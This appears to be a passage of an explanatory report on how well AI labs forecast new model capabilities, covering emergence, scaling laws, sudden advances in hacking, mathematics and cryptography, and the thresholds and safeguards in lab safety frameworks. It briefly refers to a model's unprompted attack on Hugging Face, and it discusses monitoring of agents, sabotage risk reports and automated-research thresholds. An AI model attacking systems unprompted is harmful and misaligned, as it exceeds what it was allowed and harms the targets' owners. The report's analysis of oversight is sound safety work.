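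A lab that trains one model at each size can therefore see a jump where the odds have changed only slightly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. They found the same pattern when they reset part of a real language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some versions learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored near zero. A larger model learned the format consistently. Frontier labs can't afford to repeat their largest training runs many times, so nobody knows how much luck affects their results.

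Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. In a task that required copying a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero for a long time, then rose sharply at a random point in training, when several heads had begun to focus on the relevant words. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

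This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes in the model and not only in the score. Larger models also made the change earlier on average, which fits the old observation that abilities appear as models grow. But the experiment used simple tasks, and its largest model had 410 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. We still don't know whether a skill like planning a long project arrives in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

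Researchers also disagree about how often forecasts of particular skills work. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a formula that predicts results on several popular tests directly from the pretraining budget. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) analyzed existing data on pretraining loss and task performance, and found that a straight line fitted the relationship closely only 39 per cent of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

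Both findings can be right if predictability depends on how much a developer changes at once. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability well as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even when the network's size, design and other settings change. Researchers can hold the data fixed in an experiment, but a company that wants the best possible model will usually also look for better data, which weakens the forecast.

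*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) offers a way around the problem OpenAI had with its 15 hardest questions. If a small model scores zero on a test, the researchers make the test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, such as the first part or the whole solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get bigger, much as it does when the model gets bigger, so they fit one formula to both and then set the hint to zero to forecast how a larger model will do without hints.

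This method cut the typical forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge. In the most detailed case, it used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many, and the forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Van Adrichem and colleagues hope such forecasts will help safety teams anticipate the size at which models acquire dangerous abilities.

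This is the most promising of the methods for that purpose, but it needs an existing test and, for the simplest kinds of hint, existing solutions. A company could try it on a known dangerous skill, such as a stage of a cyberattack, but could not use it to find a skill that nobody had thought to test. The models in the study were also far smaller than today's frontier models.

### Four kinds of surprise

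When the head of an AI lab says a model surprised its developers, they can mean at least four things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

An ability can arrive sooner than forecast. In the ten-step task, a model that gets 0.6 of its steps right finishes less than 1 per cent of the time, and one that gets 0.7 right finishes about 3 per cent of the time. Someone who had seen only those two results would hardly expect a model that gets 0.9 right to finish 35 per cent of the time. Better forecasting helps with surprises like this, but dates remain hard to predict. Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is impressive for a forecast about a whole field, but a company that needs a safeguard ready before a particular model comes out can't rely on a forecast that may be off by two years.

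A model can also develop abilities that nobody trained it for. In the same interview, Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas and seeing it continue the pattern. It was in effect doing linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), though not very well, and it had never seen that exact problem. OpenAI likewise did no specific training for the exams that GPT-4 passed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that some such abilities break down into memory, knowledge of language and working out the task from examples in the prompt. This helps explain the abilities afterwards, but it doesn't tell a developer which combinations to expect. Developers can respond by testing widely, including for abilities that nobody intended to teach.

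Sometimes a model already has an ability that people discover late. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers to word problems, but only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. A tester who hadn't thought to ask for this would have underestimated the largest models in particular. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. In both cases, the developers needed to spend more time testing the model they had, and better forecasts of new models would not have helped.

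A new model can also surprise developers by what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can't forecast these tendencies from the loss, and predicting them in new situations would take the theory of generalization that Pachocki says they lack. Ordinary tests can also miss changes in how a model generalizes. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the way a model generalized switched back and forth during pretraining, while its results on ten common benchmarks stayed stable.

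### Smooth progress and surprising experiments

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities while the public has swung between excitement and disappointment. Pachocki writes that OpenAI tries to make testable predictions, but he still calls its large training runs experiments whose results can surprise the people running them.

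Amodei is describing an average over many skills and several years, while Pachocki is describing the result of a particular training run. Each also accepts the other's point. Pachocki writes that over several years AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers. Amodei co-wrote the 2022 paper with the comparison to the weather, and he told Patel that he would probably not have predicted the "specific direction of code", where models advanced fastest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had seen the main dangers coming but not the exact form they would take, and he gave this as a reason for having been cautious about early regulation.

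The smooth trend has also sped up. Since April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast as in the previous two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A forecast that extended the old trend from early 2024 would have correctly predicted steady improvement but underestimated the scores by a growing margin. Amodei's phrase is fair if it means that progress never stalled, but misleading if it means that the pace was constant.

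Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) raises a more basic objection. One degree on a thermometer always represents the same difference in temperature, but no scale exists on which one extra point always represents the same amount of extra ability. A line can therefore look smooth on one measure and jagged on another, as the line for the ten-step task does when a grader switches from counting steps to counting finished tasks. This equally weakens Amodei's description of progress as "smooth" and Pachocki's expectation of further "capability jumps" of equal or larger size, since both require a scale with equal units. The objection doesn't apply to forecasts of a definite event, such as whether a model will be able to complete a particular task, and those forecasts are more useful for safety.

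Pachocki's other admission, that results get harder to interpret as models improve, is more troubling, because a lab can tolerate surprises only if it recognizes them after training. Forecasts are also biased towards skills that are easy to measure, as he thinks current training is, because every method described above starts from a score. They work best for skills like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and developers have no comparable curve for a model's judgment or restraint.

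## Which abilities arrived as expected, and which surprised the labs?

OpenAI expected reasoning models more than a year before the public saw one. The labs also had reason to expect big advances like those of 2026 in hacking, mathematics and cryptography, but these came sooner than people had planned for. No lab published a forecast for any of these four abilities like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4's loss, so most of the evidence of what developers expected comes from remarks they made in passing or afterwards.

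### Reasoning

After the RLSlow results of mid-2023, Pachocki and his colleagues bet that further training could make a pretrained model far better at reasoning in writing.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview (code-named Strawberry), in September 2024. Before then, its top model scored 23 per cent on the hardest problems in a test based on high-school mathematics competitions, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By the end of that year, its best model scored 95 per cent on the test. Mathematics suited the method because its answers are easy to check.

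Early in 2025, OpenAI's models passed the peak competitive programming rating of Mark Chen, the company's research chief. Models also got perfect scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. When Chen took that exam at school, he was one of nine students out of 8,586 to get a perfect score.

Chen says that if someone had told him in 2021 how fast the next five years would go, he would have called it crazy. That year his colleagues celebrated a model that scored 55 per cent on primary-school arithmetic problems, on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent. He says that "people are really bad at internalizing exponentials", including people inside OpenAI. So the company's leaders knew by 2023 what kind of model was coming, but the speed still surprised at least one of them. Hindsight may also have influenced Pachocki's memory of that early confidence.

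Outsiders had no such warning. The RLSlow results came more than a year before o1-preview, but people outside the lab hadn't seen them and couldn't use them to project a trend.

### Hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards against the most dangerous uses, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In the system card, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many tests. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, said the model had the skills of an advanced security researcher.

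The company instead gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, along with more than 40 other organizations, in an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. Members were to find and fix flaws in their own software before this model or a similar one became widely available. Anthropic paid for $100 million of their use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

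Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. It attributes the hacking skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This is plausible, because a hacker has to read code closely, work out what it does in a case its author overlooked, and keep trying until something works. A model that has learned to write software and solve long problems on its own has practised all three. But fixing security flaws is an ordinary part of programming, so the model had probably seen many such flaws in its coding data.

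It is less clear what Anthropic expected. In his June essay, Amodei writes that the company "could see clearly where the exponential was going". He says it foresaw two dangers in 2023 and 2024, biological weapons and autonomous misbehavior, but hacking was the ability that first led Anthropic to restrict a model in this way. He also calls it a "discovery" that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

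People who had been testing models for hacking were less likely to be surprised by Mythos Preview's ability. The AI Security Institute had tracked this ability since 2023, starting with simple questions to chatbots and making its tests harder over time. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks. No model could complete the hardest tasks before April 2025, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes another notable jump in February 2026, with Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

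In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the size of that step. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, which would have produced a model that good around November 2026. The uncertainty is large, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same period, was two to three months ahead.

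Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI found two reasons why they had seemed so. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing members received in April was much stronger. Many of the tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, and harder tests later showed the gap.

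Nearly all of these tests measure exploitation, using a known flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence of a leap there is weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organizations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

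Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. That could still be very useful, since people have to check every report.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Mythos's jump fit the trend once you account for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models bigger, though he regards that renewed growth as effectively a break in itself. According to Scientific American, Mythos was the first of a new group of models trained on the next generation of chips. If Mowshowitz is right, a forecaster might have predicted Mythos Preview better by plotting hacking scores against model size than against date, but only Anthropic knew the model's size in advance.

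The surprise was therefore mainly the timing, even though nobody had set out to teach the ability. Anthropic wasn't far ahead of its competitors for long. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

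### Mathematics

OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results a month after Pachocki wrote that the company was not prioritizing mathematics. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain very hard problems.

Pachocki never predicted that the models would be weak at mathematics, so this is not clear evidence that an ability the company had neglected surprised it. He was writing after several months of striking results. In January 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged that AI was at about the level of contest problems. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls that judgement obsolete by May. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points on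 a plane. Quanta Magazine describes this as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, each solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. An unreleased version of Astra found them, using computing that would have cost a customer about $2,000 in total. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

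The October release was much bigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. It had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took three hours of computing on average. The model solved about 9 per cent of the problems if each family answers one, or about 18 per cent if each manuscript does. It failed on most of them, but OpenAI could find the ones it could solve by trying thousands with little effort on each.

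Nobody at OpenAI seems to have forecast this in public, and staff comments along the way give mixed evidence of whether they expected it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, the researcher Sébastien Bubeck said in April that models could imitate a student's thinking for minutes two years earlier and could now do so for up to days or even a week. The next target, he said, was weeks and months. He clearly expected models to solve harder problems. He also recalled a conference about 18 months before at which 80 per cent of the mathematicians in the room thought that larger language models could never solve open research problems.

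After the August results, Yu Bai of OpenAI joked that his jaw had dropped ten times and said "this is going to be an avalanche". His colleague Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success and had not "yet" solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. Both remarks appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By early October an OpenAI model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Staff at OpenAI expected more results, but probably not so many so soon.

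Specialists outside the labs were further off in their expectations. In August Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for more than a decade, suggested to a colleague that AI might prove it one day. He thought she was joking, but the proof came two months later. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, told Mint that things happen faster than people expect, even after they have allowed for the last surprise.

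Some of the ability had also gone unnoticed for a while. Mowshowitz reports that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, proved one of the ten August results in ordinary chats once people thought to ask. Knowing that a problem has an answer within reach helps a great deal, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, it suggests that mathematicians could have had some of these proofs earlier, and that part of the summer's surprise came from people asking existing models harder questions.

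Pachocki's remark about priorities matters more for safety than for mathematics. Brown said the model behind the May result was a general-purpose language model that OpenAI had not "targeted at this problem or even at mathematics", according to Natural20. Labs do train their models on mathematical problems with checkable answers, which helps explain the skill. But if a company can become the best in the world at something it isn't prioritizing, its promise not to train a model for a dangerous skill gives little assurance that the model won't have it. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion about hacking.

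### Cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, too hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but no ordinary computer can recover them from a large enough product in any useful time. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Cryptographers trust such problems because many capable people have looked for one and failed, so a machine very good at both mathematics and hacking was always likely to threaten some of them.

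On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened a proposed digital signature scheme and found a better attack on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI was getting good at codebreaking at about the best possible time. The world was already replacing its encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, and he hoped AI would help find the bad replacements before anyone depended on them.

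Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards that the US government has adopted. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and are keeping their methods secret.

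US agencies had already reacted on 2 December, when they said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The two messages are compatible because spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it years later, once they can break the encryption. Information that must stay secret for years therefore needs stronger protection now, even if nobody can exploit the weakness today.

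British officials said a little more. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he distinguished it from a theoretical attack, published by Anthropic that Monday, on the newer, post-quantum methods. The NCSC's *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) kept the existing deadline of the start of 2031 for the most urgent changes.

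The two companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Moving quickly is easier for them than for a government because they have fewer old systems to replace. Even so, changing their plans by years suggests they probably learned something they did not expect to learn so soon, and this is better evidence of surprise than anything in the statement's careful wording.

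Whitehouse said much the same of his own agency, telling reporters that "even if this was unexpected", it fell broadly within the scenarios they had been considering, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The labs had certainly considered this ability too, since they found the weaknesses by deliberately testing for it before release. It is harder to judge how far off they were on timing, because they have also kept the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

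Two competitors made such discoveries separately, which is worrying because a single lucky result from one unusual model would be easier to dismiss. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If the ability comes with general progress in mathematics and programming, other developers will get it too, and the companies use this argument to justify continuing the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both of them to suspend it, and they appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

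### Would outside trend lines have caught them?

In all four cases, earlier models had shown a weaker form of the ability, and the main surprise was how soon the strong form came. An outsider with good tests could have predicted most of what happened in hacking, but would have been wrong about the timing by about seven months. That is a large error for a bank that needs to repair its software before attackers have the same model.

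Trend lines would have predicted progress less well in other areas. Reasoning models came from a change in training that outsiders could not see. The usual mathematics tests stopped being informative once models scored close to 100 per cent, and no standard score measured how close a model was to solving problems that no human had solved. Cryptography had no public trend line, only a hint from the July results. In each of these areas, developers had better evidence than anyone else because they had test results from unreleased models. They did not always foresee the next step, but they usually knew about it months before the public.

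These four cases also make AI progress look more surprising than it is, because people remember the abilities that arrived unexpectedly. Other abilities, such as telling promising research ideas from dead ends, have come more slowly than many people hoped, but this gets less attention because people rarely announce what a new model still can't do.

None of these trend lines measures how likely a model is to use its abilities without being told to. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks when its researchers explicitly directed it to attack and gave it access to a network, so the result was no warning of the unprompted attack on Hugging Face.

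## How do expectations about the next model enter safety plans?

A safety framework is supposed to use the months when only the developers know about a new ability. Filters that stop a model from helping to make weapons can take many months to build and test. A company that starts this work only when a model proves dangerous must either delay the model or release it only partly protected, so companies have to plan for models that don't exist yet.

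### From a named danger to a decision

A company first decides which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lists an ability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Requiring risks to be measurable leaves out dangers such as the slow drift into dependence that Altman described to the bankers.

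The company then sets a capability threshold for each danger. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that could give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. It also has a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

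Someone also has to estimate when a model might reach the threshold. The simplest way is to extend the trend in past models' test scores, as Epoch AI did for hacking. If the trend reaches the threshold within a year and the safeguards take a year to build, work on them should start now.

Testers then check models at intervals. They can't observe a real terrorist attack being prepared, so they use substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the labs founded, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. Such trials are slow and expensive, so companies rely more on question sets and comparisons with experts. A low score on these is reassuring, because a model that lacks the facts can't teach them. A high score is harder to interpret, because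 carrying out an attack takes more than knowing the facts. Question sets and expert comparisons are therefore much better at ruling out a danger than at proving that it exists.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It expected that it might one day face attackers with the resources of a state. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic was only moderately confident of finishing by January 2027, but it finished on 6 October 2026.

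At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. At both companies, the people who make the final decision also have to worry about competitors and revenue.

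### Where the forecast enters

The three best-known frameworks use forecasts in different places. Google DeepMind builds them into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, defines dangerous levels of ability that it calls critical capability levels. The early-warning tests for each level have an alert threshold, which is meant to leave time to run the tests again before a model becomes dangerous. Under the February 2025 version, the company can test more often or change the threshold if progress speeds up.

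Google DeepMind used this method in spring 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the critical level, according to its model card, but the company thought revisions in the next few months might reach it, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

OpenAI's forecasts mostly affect what it prepares for, while its thresholds apply to the model being tested. When OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it listed forecasting risks as one of the framework's tasks, alongside tracking and evaluating them. The second version dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's highest threshold for self-improving AI has both a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an agent that is better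 at research than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is progress that used to take a whole model generation taking a fifth of the time, for several months in a row. Anyone who waits for the lagging indicator will therefore confirm the speedup only after it has lasted for months.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that automation plausibly helped to cause. It also promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if it has or will imminently have a model that poses that risk, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met. With at least two other labs close behind, it is hard to see when they would be.

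### What happens when a test is inconclusive

After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how near the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which its internal governance bodies review. OpenAI's advisory group can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The framework leaves that choice to the group's judgment, though OpenAI has several times treated an uncertain case as if the model had crossed the threshold. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

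Anthropic used to have the strictest rule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had to put stronger safeguards in place unless it could show that a model was far enough from a threshold, so inconclusive tests also triggered the safeguards. Its first policy, from 2023, also committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

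In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, and an inconclusive test no longer has an automatic consequence. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, saying whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and why. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it argues that a careful company that pauses by itself lets careless ones set the pace.

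Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had explained why the old rule was becoming hard to apply. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. A rule that requires safeguards whenever a company can't rule out danger works only while tests can settle the question. After that, the rule applies to every model, and the company has to either keep the strictest safeguards in place or change the rule. Anthropic changed it, and now publishes more but makes fewer commitments that outsiders can hold it to.

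### How early must the alarm sound?

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and testers measure it every three. Between two tests it can grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. A model that scores just under 60 per cent of the threshold can therefore be followed three months later by one that scores just under 100 per cent, and the alarm has to sound at about 60 per cent. In general,

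alarm level = threshold × 2^(−t/d)

where t is the time between tests and d is the doubling time. If the ability doubles every two months instead, it grows 2.8-fold between tests, and the alarm has to sound at about 35 per cent.

This assumes that the safeguards are ready when the alarm sounds. If they need two more months, t becomes five months, and the alarm has to sound at 42 per cent of the threshold with the slower doubling and 18 per cent with the faster one. Most models will set off an alarm placed at 18 per cent, and a company may come to ignore it.

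Measurement error makes the problem worse. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours and an alarm at 24, the central estimate would have been well below the alarm and the upper end of the interval well past the threshold.

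Anthropic's first policy had a similar margin, measured in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) instead of time. The company tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, and aimed to set the warning level a factor of six below the threshold. If a model just missed the warning level, the next test would come after at most a fourfold increase, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the threshold.

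Anthropic gave up the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing couldn't yet support a precise number. Reviewing the policy's first year, it admitted that its tests in one area were never designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk small as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. It also lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, partly because its last round had been three days late and teams were rushing. If abilities double every four months, that change lowers the safe alarm level from 60 to 35 per cent. The longer gap may have been worth it for the better tests it allowed, but only if progress stayed slow.

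This calculation fails if ability jumps suddenly. The title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the arrival of Mythos Preview as such a jump. At that pace, an ability that normally doubles every four months would quadruple in two. If a company's last model stood at 59 per cent of the threshold, just below the alarm, its next would be at more than twice the threshold. Testing the finished models more often wouldn't help, because there would be no model in between to test. The alarm also fails for abilities that small models lack altogether, because there is no partial score to set it off.

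Companies can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by testing unfinished models during training and by testing the separate skills that a dangerous task requires, which may improve more gradually than performance on the whole task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Safeguards switched on before proof

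Since 2025 the companies have dealt with this uncertainty mainly by acting early. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which added stronger protections, including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security against model theft. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the biology threshold, but it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* that it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model.

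OpenAI did much the same for models it had not yet released. In June 2025 it announced that it expected coming models to reach its High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI switched on the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

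In December 2025 OpenAI extended this approach to hacking. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles for hackers, had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It released the first model it treated that way in February 2026.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out "Critical" ability, the next level up, in its unreleased Astra model. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI isolated the testing environments, limited the model's access to networks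 and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had reached that level.

In that case the precaution was right, and waiting for certainty would have meant more than three weeks without protection while staff used the model inside the company. Precautionary filters also block some legitimate biologists and security researchers along with the criminals. The policy is still sensible where the harm would be irreversible and a false alarm only annoys a customer. But once a company treats every new model as High, the High rating no longer gives it any information about the model, and it still has to judge whether the model reaches the next threshold up.

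### What the biology tests can settle

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biology threshold, which covers known kinds of weapon. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new kinds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgment but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a step change in advance.

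His doubt is reasonable because the higher threshold is hard to test. Testers can check whether a model explains a known procedure correctly, but to check whether it has invented a dangerous new one, somebody would have to try it, which no responsible laboratory would do. Testers have to rely on harmless substitutes and on experts' opinions of the model's ideas, and both are better for detecting gradual improvement than for determining when a model can do without the expert.

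The best direct evidence about the lower threshold comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

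These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. So the models might have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

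The trial covered models from the same period as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so both companies probably switched on their safeguards before novices could gain much in the laboratory, as they intended. The result doesn't show that the models of late 2026 are equally harmless, because Claude Opus 5.5 is several generations newer. The trial ran in one summer and was published the following February, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Trials like this give the most convincing evidence, but they will always describe models that companies have already replaced, so decisions about new models will keep depending on question sets and trend lines.

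Commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" depend on accurate capability tests, and many people outside the labs think the tests are too weak for this. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, argued that they were not on track for the role that companies and governments expected them to play.

### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026 Anthropic went beyond precaution and declared, based on a forecast, that a threshold for automated AI research had been met. One way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think it is close to doing. The other is for the pace of progress to double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause.

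Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, not of researchers' output. If computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain in a year, together they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations. In July the company clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process.

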